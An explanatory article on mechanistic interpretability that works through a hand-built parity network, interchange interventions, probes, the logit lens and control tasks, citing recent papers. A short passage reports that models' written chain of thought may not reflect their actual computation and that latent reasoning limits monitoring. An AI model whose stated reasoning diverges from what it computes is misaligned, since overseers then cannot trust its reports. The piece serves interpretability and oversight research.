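# Finding the intermediate questions a neural network answers, and testing which of them are real

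## What it means for a network to answer a sub-question

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the numbers used in those steps, often billions of them, until the outputs are right. The finished network includes no explanation of how it produces those outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to supply one, often as a list of smaller questions the network answers along the way. For example, a language model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is" may compute whether the subject is plural, and a network that adds long numbers may compute whether each column carries a one. Such explanations are easy to invent, and some that sound right are false. Testing one requires stating the claim exactly.

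### Layers, weights and hidden states

A neural network computes in layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Activations depend on the input, even though the weights are fixed once training ends.

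A hidden state is the list of activations that one layer holds for one input. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have a separate hidden state for each token position at each layer. A direction is a weighted combination of the numbers in a hidden state, such as the first activation plus twice the third. Researchers study directions because the answer to one question often can't be found in a single neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early work studied neurons one at a time and found that many of them respond to several kinds of feature. The answer may therefore lie along a direction that combines the activations of many neurons.

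Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares reverse engineering a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program's binary code, the activations to its memory, and neurons or directions to its variables. A reverse engineer has no variable names and must work out where in memory each variable is stored and what it represents. Olah argues that a variable ultimately gets its meaning from how the program's operations use it. The definition of a sub-question's answer depends mainly on the same idea.

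### What the claim asserts

A sub-question is a function from inputs to a set of answers. "Is the subject plural?" maps each sentence to yes or no, and "What is the tens digit?" maps each number to a digit from 0 to 9. A decomposition is a set of sub-questions and a rule that combines their answers into an output. It matches the network's behaviour when f(x) = r(q1(x), …, qk(x)) for every input x in the range of interest, where f(x) is the network's output, q1 to qk are the sub-questions and r is the rule.

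Many different decompositions can yield the same outputs, so it is easy to find one that matches a network's behaviour. Saying that the network *answers* a sub-question q makes two further claims about its internals. First, some part of a hidden state varies with the answer, so that a fixed way of reading that part gives q(x) for each input x. Second, later steps use that part as the answer. Whenever it reads as a given answer, the rest of the network produces the output that r assigns to that answer, however that part came to be in that state.

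To show that a network uses some activations "as the answer" to a sub-question, a researcher has to change them and see the specific change in output that the rule predicts. If the researcher scrambles them and the output goes wrong, that shows only that they had some influence. "Answer" is shorthand for the two conditions on information and use, and it does not imply that the network understands anything.

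Any question whose answer depends on the input counts as a sub-question, which is a very permissive definition. Olah objects to a similar definition of "feature" (roughly, a unit of what a network represents) as any function of the input, because it puts an arbitrary mixture such as "car or cat" on a par with "car". For sub-questions, this permissiveness does little harm as long as they are only candidates. The condition on use then rules out many of them, though it will not always favour the tidier question. If a network's later steps treat cars and cats alike, "is it a car or a cat?" describes that network better than "is it a car?"

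The two conditions have a counterpart in philosophy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three criteria from earlier work by Harding for saying that an internal state represents a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the state could misrepresent the property. Philosophers disagree about the third. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it because it holds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The dispute matters little for testing. If later steps treat a state as the answer, a wrong state will make them act on a wrong answer, and an experimenter can cause this deliberately.

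### The parity network

Geiger and colleagues also give a network small enough to work through by hand. It performs hierarchical equality, a task from psychology in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within one pair (same or different) is also the relation within the other. In the network's version, the objects are four inputs, x1 to x4, each 0 or 1. The correct output is "yes" if the inputs match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" otherwise. This is equivalent to asking whether the number of ones is even, hence the name "parity network".

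| Stage | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | H1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), H2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), H3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), H4 = ReLU(x4 − x3) |
| Shorthand | a = H1 + H2, b = H3 + H4 |
| Layer 2 | ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a, b |
| Output | ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) − 0.99a − 0.99b |
| Verdict | "yes" if the output is 0 or less, "no" if it is above 0 |

For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, H1 in layer 1 is ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, H2 is ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, and H3 and H4 are both 0, so a = 1 and b = 0. Layer 2 then holds 1, 0, 1, 0. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, just above zero, and the verdict is "no". This is correct because the left pair differs and the right pair matches.

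Changing the last two inputs gives 1, 0, 0, 1. H1 is still 1 and H2 is still 0, but H4 is now ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, so a and b both equal 1. Layer 2 holds 0, 0, 1, 1, and the output is −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98. The verdict is "yes", which is again correct because both pairs differ.

Every one of the sixteen possible inputs falls into one of four cases, with four inputs in each.

| x1 and x2 | x3 and x4 | a | b | Output | Verdict |
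|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| different | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| equal | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | yes |

At least one text version of the paper omits the two minus signs in the output weights. With both weights at +0.99, the network would output 1.98 when both pairs differ, and so give the wrong verdict on four inputs. The example derives from a larger network in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and that network's closed formula subtracts both terms. The smaller network also passes its output through a final ReLU, which turns −1.98 into 0 without changing any verdict.

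The sub-questions are "is x1 equal to x2?" and "is x3 equal to x4?", and the rule gives "yes" when their answers agree. The network has the information to answer both, because a is 0 exactly when x1 equals x2, and b is 0 exactly when x3 equals x4. a lies along the direction in layer 1 that gives H1 and H2 a weight of 1 each and H3 and H4 a weight of 0.

The weights settle the matter of use. Layer 2 receives H1 and H2 only through their sum, so once a equals 1 the rest of the network proceeds as it would for a mismatched left pair, whether or not the left pair really mismatches. To see this, run the network on 1, 1, 1, 1 and overwrite H3 with 1. Now b is 1, the output is 0.01 and the verdict is "no". That is the wrong verdict for this input and the right one for an input whose right-hand pair differs. (The systematic form of this manoeuvre, the interchange intervention, copies the new value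 from a run on another input.)

The claim fails for a different pairing. "Is x1 equal to x3?" and "is x2 equal to x4?", with the same rule, also give the correct verdict on all sixteen inputs, but the network does not answer them. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both leave all four neurons of layer 1 at zero, although the answer to both questions is yes for the first input and no for the second. Philosophers have argued that any system can be said to run any computation if the reading is free enough, but no reading of this hidden state, however free, can distinguish the two inputs.

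The parity network's inventors chose its weights by hand so that the answers would be easy to see. Training does not produce weights this easy to read. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a network trained on hierarchical equality. Researchers could not tell from its weights whether it compared the pairs in this way. They found the two answers only by searching for a suitable rotation of the hidden state, meaning the right set of directions.

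### Choosing the grain, and information that nothing uses

The parity network has more than one true decomposition. H1 is 1 exactly when x1 is larger than x2, and H2 is 1 exactly when x2 is larger than x1. So the network also answers the finer questions "is x1 larger?" and "is x2 larger?", and the same two questions for x3 and x4. A pair is mismatched when the answer to either of its questions is yes. One could also describe the whole network as answering a single question, whether the number of ones is even, and leave out the steps in between.

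*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* breaks the move from a finer description to a coarser one into three operations. In the parity network, these operations drop the neurons that match no sub-question (all of layer 2), merge neurons into groups (H1 with H2, H3 with H4), and merge numerical values into answers (0 becomes "equal", and 1 in either neuron becomes "different"). How much to merge depends on what the description is for. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird is trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Saying that the parity network gave "no" on 1, 0, 1, 1 because x1 was larger than x2 is misleading in the same way, since it would also have given "no" if x2 had been larger. The relevant fact is that x1 and x2 differed.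 Someone repairing a broken weight, however, may well want the finer description.

The example also shows that a network can hold information it does not use. When x1 and x2 differ, layer 1 records which is larger, and anyone who inspects H1 and H2 can read this off without error. But later steps respond to H1 and H2 identically, so they cannot distinguish the two cases. The network answers "is x1 larger?" and "is x2 larger?" as steps toward determining whether either is true. A researcher who inferred from perfect readability alone that later steps treat the two cases differently would be wrong.

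*Use and usability* (2026), a survey of the concept of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, describes a lowest level at which any state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the information affects behaviour. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. Claims about sub-questions need more than this, because a system may not use the information it carries. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recounts that researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

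*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) found a similar gap in a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The task was to extract the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The obvious procedure is to compute B to the power D, divide N by the result, round down, and take the remainder on dividing by B. (For position 1 of 47 in base 5, counting positions from 0, 47 ÷ 5 = 9.4, which rounds down to 9, and dividing 9 by 5 leaves a remainder of 4.) Each intermediate quantity could be decoded from the network's activations, but tests found that the network did not use these quantities to form its answer. N, B and D reached the output largely by separate routes. The paper notes that this does not prove that the model never carries out the procedure. Still, a reader who had seen only the decoding results would probably have concluded that it does.

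### Steps that a model writes out

Language models can also produce sub-questions as text. Given a word problem, a model may write "first find the cost of one ticket", write down the cost and continue from there. This is called chain-of-thought reasoning, and anyone can read its intermediate answers. Unlike answers in a hidden state, these answers are turned into tokens and read back in as ordinary text. Each written token carries only the one word, but later positions in a transformer can still draw on hidden states from earlier ones. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of reasoning about chess, therefore overstates the loss a little when it describes everything else the hidden state held at that moment as lost.

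The evidence suggests that the text a model writes is not a transcript of its computation, so a list of sub-questions can't simply be copied from it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, concludes that models use the written tokens as an external memory, but also run several pathways in parallel and take shortcuts. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues a stronger position and cites work in which hidden states carried information about whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing the relevant reasoning. Stopping the model at that point reduced performance little or not at all. So a model may write out a step whose result its hidden states already contain, and it may depend on a step that never appears in the text. Written sub-questions are a good source of hypotheses about the hidden ones, but each hypothesis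 needs its own test.

### What a true decomposition is good for

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. In the parity network, for example, "do the two pairs agree?" and "is the number of ones even?" describe the outputs equally well on inputs of 0 and 1, but they lead to different predictions for the input 7, 7, 3, 5. The first predicts "no", because the left pair matches and the right pair differs. The second, extended in the natural way to "is the total even?", predicts "yes", because the total is 22. Running the network gives a = 0 and b = 2, an output of 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the verdict "no". Only the description that was also true of the hidden states predicted the new output correctly.

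The decomposition holds only over a limited range of inputs, which we can work out from the weights. If one pair's gap is more than 199 times the other's, the network answers "no" even though both pairs differ. For example, on the input 0, 1, 0, 200, the output is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01. A claim that a network uses a particular decomposition should therefore include the range of inputs over which it holds.

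There is less evidence for this kind of prediction in large language models, but it is encouraging. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which locating the relevant variables inside a model helped to predict its behaviour on altered versions of a task. In one example, the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

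A decomposition also helps locate faults. Suppose the weight from x2 to H1 changes from −1 to 0. H1 now equals x1, so the network treats 1, 1 as a mismatch and gets all four inputs that begin 1, 1 wrong. The version with the missing minus signs also gets four inputs wrong, so the two broken networks have the same score on a test of all sixteen. Someone who knows the sub-questions can tell them apart by checking a and b. If the weight has changed, a is 1 for some equal pairs, so the error is in the comparison of x1 with x2. In the network with the missing minus signs, a and b are always right, so the error is in how the output combines them.

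Models can also reason without writing the steps down. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour among the field's goals. A transcript helps with this only to the extent that it contains the relevant steps, and some designs produce no transcript. The models in *The Weight of Silence* feed a hidden state back in place of a written token for a set number of steps, and put only the final answer into words. An auditor can then examine only the model's weights and hidden states to learn what it worked out along the way.

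## Stating the sub-questions and choosing inputs that could refute them

"The network checks whether its two pairs agree" is a reasonable guess about the parity network, but no experiment can refute it as it stands, because it leaves out which neurons do the checking and what should happen when someone changes them.

The first step is to draw a graph. Arrows run from x1 and x2 to "is x1 equal to x2?", from x3 and x4 to "is x3 equal to x4?", and from both questions to the verdict. No arrow runs from x3 to the first question, so changing x3 must never change its answer. The next step is to say where in the network each answer is located. Here the first lies along H1 + H2 in layer 1 and the second along H3 + H4. For a language model, the location also includes a token position.

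*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) similarly requires AI agents to specify, in each hypothesis about a part of a network, what the part computes, which tokens it operates on and what it contributes to later steps.

Researchers should say where in the network they expect to find the answer to a sub-question before they see results, because even a small network has many places to look. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or (whether exactly one of two inputs is 1). They tried two candidate explanations in every possible placement and found 159 placements in which every swap between inputs gave the predicted output.

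The last step is to write down what each test should give. For the parity network, the list looks like this:

| Test | If the guess is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read H1 + H2 | 0 on the eight inputs where x1 equals x2, 1 on the other eight | The same reading occurs with both answers |
| Set H1 and H2 to 0 | The verdict goes wrong on exactly the eight inputs where x1 and x2 differ | The errors fall elsewhere, or there are none |
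| Copy H1 and H2 from a source input into a base input | The verdict fits the source's left pair and the base's right pair | The verdict follows another rule, or never changes |
| Trace the weights | Only x1 and x2 feed H1 and H2, and later steps use their sum | Other inputs feed them, or later steps ignore them |

A failed test is evidence against the graph's claim about the named location, but often not against much else. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes two attempts to change how a language model carries when adding, one by swapping a learned set of directions and one by copying hidden states over a short run of tokens. Neither supported a simple account of how the model carries. The paper cautions that this does not show that the network lacks carry information. The information may be at another layer, or in a form that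 the swap did not capture.

### Rivals that behave identically

The four inputs of the parity network can form pairs in three ways: {x1, x2 | x3, x4}, {x1, x3 | x2, x4} and {x1, x4 | x2, x3}. All three give the correct verdict on all sixteen inputs if the verdict is "yes" exactly when both pairs match or neither does. Two numbers that are each 0 or 1 match exactly when their sum is even, so the verdict is "yes" when the two sums are both even or both odd. In either case the total of all four inputs is even, and that total is the same for every pairing.

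The null hypothesis is that the network answers no sub-questions and has simply stored the right outputs. Such a network is easy to build for this task with eight neurons, one for each input that has an odd number of ones. The neuron for 1, 1, 1, 0 computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − x4 − 2), which is 1 on that input and 0 on the other fifteen. The verdict is "no" if any of the eight neurons is active. This lookup network also gets all sixteen inputs right, without ever comparing a pair. Template matching is a looser version, in which a neuron responds to anything that resembles a stored example.

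Inputs outside the original range can sometimes separate these rivals easily. The parity network outputs "no" on 7, 7, 3, 5, which counts against the other two pairings, since both predict "yes". On 2, 2, 2, 2 the parity network outputs "yes" and the lookup network outputs "no". But many tasks have no natural inputs of this kind, and a network may behave oddly on inputs far from its training data, regardless of how it behaves on ordinary ones.

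The number of rivals grows quickly with the complexity of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for exclusive-or built from "and", "or" and "not" with at most three levels of nesting. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two small, noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain. Their outputs follow identical probabilities when read two steps after the input, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four.

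In the same paper, He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer from one input to another more than 90% of the time. This set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Accuracy therefore did not reveal even a difference in how the networks store an answer, which is a milder difference than answering different questions.

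### Choosing pairs on which the rivals disagree

The three pairings imply different things about what H1 and H2 hold. We can distinguish them by using 0, 0, 0, 0 as the base and copying H1 and H2 from a source. The other answer still comes from the base, where all four values are equal, so the verdict should be "yes" if the copied answer is "equal" and "no" if it is "different". The table gives the prediction for every pair that H1 and H2 might compare. The last row covers the lookup network, with all eight of its neurons copied.

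| What the copied part holds | Source 1, 0, 0, 0 | Source 0, 1, 0, 0 | Source 1, 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is x1 equal to x2? | no | no | no |
| Is x1 equal to x3? | no | yes | no |
| Is x1 equal to x4? | no | yes | yes |
| Is x2 equal to x3? | yes | no | yes |
| Is x2 equal to x4? | yes | no | no |
| Is x3 equal to x4? | yes | yes | no |
| Stored final verdicts | no | no | yes |

The first source alone rules out three of the seven rows. The second rules out every rival comparison but not the lookup network, because both sources have an odd number of ones and their stored verdict is "no". Only the third source, in which both pairs differ and the correct verdict is "yes", distinguishes the lookup network from the first row. The parity network gives "no" all three times.

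A swap that merely damaged the network might also produce three "no"s, so the set needs at least one pair of inputs where the hypothesis predicts a change from "no" to "yes". With 0, 0, 1, 0 as the base, the network answers "no". Copying H1 and H2 from 1, 0, 0, 0 should change the answer to "yes", because both pairs of values then count as different, and the network does answer "yes".

He and colleagues quantify how much a good choice of trials helps. If a researcher accepts a probability α of asserting a false claim, any procedure that is sure to assert the claim when it is true needs at least log(1/α)/D trials on average. D is the information each trial gives, under the best available mix of trials, for distinguishing the network from the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. If the two respond identically in every available trial, D is zero and no amount of data will help.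 Adding pairs on which the two respond differently raises D.

The number of trials a test needs can be predicted well enough to record in advance. He et al. registered 223 claims about seven language models, each with an expected range for the number of trials, before testing them. The claims concerned attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions, and had the form "at most k heads are enough to carry this answer". The tests confirmed 220 claims, and for 89% of those the number of trials fell within the registered range. The more common practice is to measure success on a fixed batch of inputs and base the claim on the result. In six smaller models, using that practice with 100 prompts led to accepting claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

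### Separating a carry from its correlates

Two-digit addition has a natural sub-question, whether the ones digits produce a carry, and several other quantities vary with the answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, represents the addition as a graph. In it, the two ones digits determine the ones digit of the result and the carry, which is 1 when the ones digits add up to 10 or more. The carry and the two tens digits determine the tens and hundreds digits of the result. The benchmark tests for the carry at each layer, at the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt.

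The simplest correlate of a carry is the size of the ones digits. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry. Guessing "carry" whenever either digit is 7 or more gives the right answer for 82 of the 100. A classifier that reads "carry" from a hidden state with 82% accuracy may therefore be detecting only large digits. Testing it on the other 18 pairs can distinguish the two possibilities. For example, 5 + 5 carries without a large digit, while 9 + 0 has a large digit but doesn't carry.

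The sum of the ones digits is harder to separate from the carry, because inputs with the same sum always have the same carry. But inputs with very different sums can also have the same carry, and swapping the copied part between them should change nothing if that part holds only the carry. For example, the base could be 14 + 25 = 39, where the ones digits sum to 9, so there is no carry.

| What the copied part holds | Source 35 + 45 = 80 | Source 30 + 40 = 70 |
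|---|---|---|
| The carry | 49 | 39 |
| The sum of the ones digits | 40 | 30 |
| The tens digit of the result | 89 | 79 |
| The whole result | 80 | 70 |

With the first source, the carry changes from 0 to 1, so the tens digit rises from 3 to 4 and the ones digit stays at 9. Each rival predicts a different number. With the second source, only the carry hypothesis predicts that the answer will stay 39.

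A less carefully chosen pair of inputs can fail to distinguish the carry from other quantities. One of the benchmark's own pairs has 17 + 75 = 92 as the base and 11 + 71 = 82 as the source. (The main text says such pairs leave the carry unchanged, but this one removes it, as the appendix says such pairs should.) Copying the carry from the source into the base predicts 82, but so does copying the sum of the ones digits, the tens digit of the result or the whole result. Mueller and colleagues recognised part of this problem when they concluded that an apparent carry in the language model Llama 3.1 was probably the tens digit of the result.

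Pairs like 17 + 75 and 11 + 71 are still useful because they keep the tens digits fixed, which limits the side effects of a swap. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend narrow variations for exploring what a part tracks. To confirm a hypothesis, they recommend a wide range of inputs that varies every quantity in it. They stress that a swap can only be used to study what differs between the two inputs. For example, if a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while copying from an Italian translation locates those that deal with the language.

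Multiple-choice questions allow a similar contrast. A model might first work out the position of the right option and then look up its letter, or it might carry the letter directly. For example, the base might have options A to D with the third one correct, and the source might have options W to Z with the first one correct. If the copied part holds the position, the model should answer "A", the first letter in the base, but if it holds the letter, the model should answer "W". Mueller and colleagues built such pairs, changing the position and the letters together so that the two hypotheses predict different outputs.

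### Answers that never vary

Contrasting pairs can't be used to test a question whose answer is the same on every test input. Suppose someone tests the parity network only on the eight inputs where x3 equals x4. H3 and H4 are always 0, so replacing them with their average over these inputs changes nothing. This wrongly suggests that the network only compares x1 with x2. Averaging over all sixteen inputs instead avoids this mistake. It sets b to 0.5, and the output is then 0.005 when x1 equals x2 and −0.985 when they differ, so the network gets all eight test inputs wrong.

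Wang, Variengien and colleagues faced this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Every such sentence repeats a name, so an average over these sentences would keep the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. The researchers therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Those sentences kept the same grammatical templates, though, so the test would still miss any part of the model that responds only to the template.

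In a similar example from Heimersheim and Nanda, swapping between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds parts that distinguish the two people, but misses any that detect a political leader or prepare the output of a country name. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) deliberately uses three-digit sums that never produce a carry, which makes it easier to study each digit separately. Experiments on those sums therefore can't reveal how the model carries.

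Researchers usually study one task at a time, so the answer to "which task is this?" is the one most likely to stay constant across their inputs. A language model may consist of many small algorithms, each for one kind of task, plus a classifier that decides which to run on a given input. Related tasks would share some steps, so the algorithms might form a tree, with closely related tasks on neighbouring branches. Researchers who test only one task would then find one algorithm and miss the classifier, which could be the more complicated of the two. Alternatively, there may be no separate classifier, and all the algorithms could run on every input, with most producing nothing because the pattern they respond to is absent. Researchers can only tell which account is right by using inputs from several tasks.

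Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, trained small transformers on a task where this question has two answers. After one cue, the model must copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it must ignore the prompt and use a memorised list. In six of the trained models, deleting components showed that the two rules relied on different groups of them. Networks can therefore divide their work by task when the training data requires it, but this result doesn't show how far a model trained on ordinary text does so.

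A researcher may find different circuits (subsets of a network's parts and connections that can perform a task) for two kinds of input. To show that the network treats the two kinds differently, the researcher still has to test each circuit on the other kind. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models, all for the same copying task, using sets of words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found with one set of words helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

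### Explaining a part in full or the whole in outline

A hypothesis should also specify how much of the network it covers, since that determines which inputs can refute it. The formula for H1 and H2 completely explains one part of the parity network, giving their exact values for any x1 and x2, but it doesn't predict the verdict. The hypothesis "Layer 1 compares inputs, and later steps compare the comparisons" covers the whole network in outline. It doesn't predict any activation exactly, but even one pair handled differently would refute it.

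Most circuit studies examine one narrow task in detail. Wang and colleagues described 26 attention heads for a single type of sentence, and inputs of that type can refute their account. An outline of the whole network needs inputs from many tasks and makes looser predictions, such as that two tasks share their early steps. If the outline includes a task classifier, it can help researchers choose inputs that change the classifier's answer, and a detailed study of one branch can show that the outline is wrong.

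## Reading an answer out of the network's hidden states

H1 + H2 is easy to read in the parity network because the weights show which direction to look along. In a trained network, nobody knows the direction in advance, so researchers usually look for it by training a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict the answer to one sub-question from a hidden state. If the probe predicts well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the hidden state carries information about the answer. This is evidence about the first of the two conditions for answering a sub-question, the one on information.

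### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose the question is whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A researcher collects sentences, labels each one yes or no, and runs the language model on all of them with its weights frozen. For each sentence, the researcher records the hidden state at one layer and one token position. The researcher then trains the probe on most of these hidden states, adjusting its weights until its predictions fit the labels, and keeps the rest for testing. The score is usually the share of test sentences the probe gets right, which means little unless compared with the score for always guessing the most common answer. Repeating this at every layer shows where the answer becomes readable.

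A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. For a yes-or-no question, this amounts to choosing a direction and a cut-off. A more powerful probe is a small neural network, with one or more layers of ReLU neurons before the prediction.

A linear probe takes a weighted sum, which is also the first step in each of the network's own neurons, so a later neuron could pick up whatever the probe finds. A more powerful probe could detect an answer stored in a form that no single direction captures, but it may also compute the answer itself rather than read it from the hidden states.

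How well a probe performs also depends on the inputs used to test it. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to read language learners' proficiency from hidden states. On new texts from the same collections, the probes' average agreement with the true levels was 0.587, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On other collections it fell to 0.379, only 0.043 above the baseline. The probes had apparently relied on features such as topic, which correlated with proficiency in the original collections.

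### Probing the parity network

The parity network has only sixteen inputs, so we can work out the best score that any probe could reach.

| Question | Linear probe on the raw input | Linear probe on layer 1 | Best possible probe on layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is x1 equal to x2? | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Is x1 equal to x3? | 75% | 56.25% | 62.5% |
| Is x1 larger than x2? | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Is the correct verdict "yes"? | 68.75% | 75% | 100% |

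A linear probe on the raw input can't always answer "is x1 equal to x2?", because no straight line separates 0, 0 and 1, 1 from 0, 1 and 1, 0. It gets at most three of the four combinations right, and access to x3 and x4 doesn't help. Layer 1 makes the answer linearly readable, since a probe there only has to check whether H1 + H2 is above 0.5.

For "is x1 equal to x3?", the limit comes from lost information. Layer 1 maps the sixteen inputs to nine distinct hidden states. When both pairs match, four inputs share one state, and any guess is right for two of them. When exactly one pair matches, eight inputs share four states, two to a state, and any guess is right for one input in each state. When both pairs differ, each of the four inputs has its own state, so a probe can get all four right. The best possible probe therefore gets 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 of the sixteen inputs right, or 62.5%.

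For the verdict, a linear probe on layer 1 can do no better than answering "yes" when a + b is 0 and "no" otherwise, which is wrong on the four inputs where both pairs differ. A probe with two ReLU neurons can compute ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) and get the verdict right on every input, but those are the same two neurons the network has in layer 2. The probe is performing layer 2's computation, so a researcher who concluded that layer 1 had computed the verdict would place it one layer too early. A powerful enough probe would score 100% on all four questions from the raw input, since the input determines every answer.

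The remaining question, "is x1 larger than x2?", is the earlier example of information that the network doesn't use. A linear probe along H1 − H2 answers it perfectly, but layer 2 receives only H1 + H2.

### Reading with the network's own output layer

A language model already contains a reader of hidden states, its output layer, which turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) credits to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, applies that layer early. This is possible because each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, so hidden states have the same length throughout. In the notation of *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025), simplified slightly, the reading at layer l is

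p = softmax(W · Norm(h)),

where h is the hidden state at layer l, Norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, W is the output layer's weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. If a model works out that Dallas is in Texas on the way to naming the state's capital, "Texas" might rank high at a middle layer.

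The lens needs no labels and no training, so it can't learn the task as a probe can. However, it only finds answers that correspond to a token, and only when the network stores them in the format its output layer expects. The parity network gives an extreme case of the second problem. Its output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, and layer 1 happens to hold four numbers as well, so we can apply the weights there. The reading is a − 0.99b. It gives the right verdict on the eight inputs where x3 equals x4 and the wrong one on the other eight, no better than a coin toss, although layer 1 holds both answers perfectly. (This network has no running total, so there was never much reason for the lens to work on it.)

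Transformers have a milder version of the same problem. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the lens often produces gibberish in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it favours some tokens over others almost to the end of the network, and that it works poorly on several models, including BLOOM. The paper proposes the tuned lens, which learns a translation for each layer that brings the reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The lens is trained to match that prediction whether or not it is true, so the training doesn't directly teach it the right answers. Neither lens shows what later layers do with a reading. According to *PatchLens* (2026), later layers may overwrite a token that ranks high at layer 10, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

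### Controls for the probe and for the input

A probe may score well because the hidden state contains the answer or because the probe itself learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to separate the two. In their real task, a probe tagged each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

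| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe scored a tenth of a point higher on the real task but could memorise much more. Cutting it to ten neurons barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is the most popular way of restraining a probe, but it didn't reliably help.

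Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this design because the control gives "love" one fixed tag, when in real text it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, so the control may be trivial and unlike real language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with, roughly, the number of bits needed to convey the labels to someone who has the hidden states, which penalises a probe that needs a complex model or a lot of data to predict the labels well. *Pareto Probing* (2020)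 weighs a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

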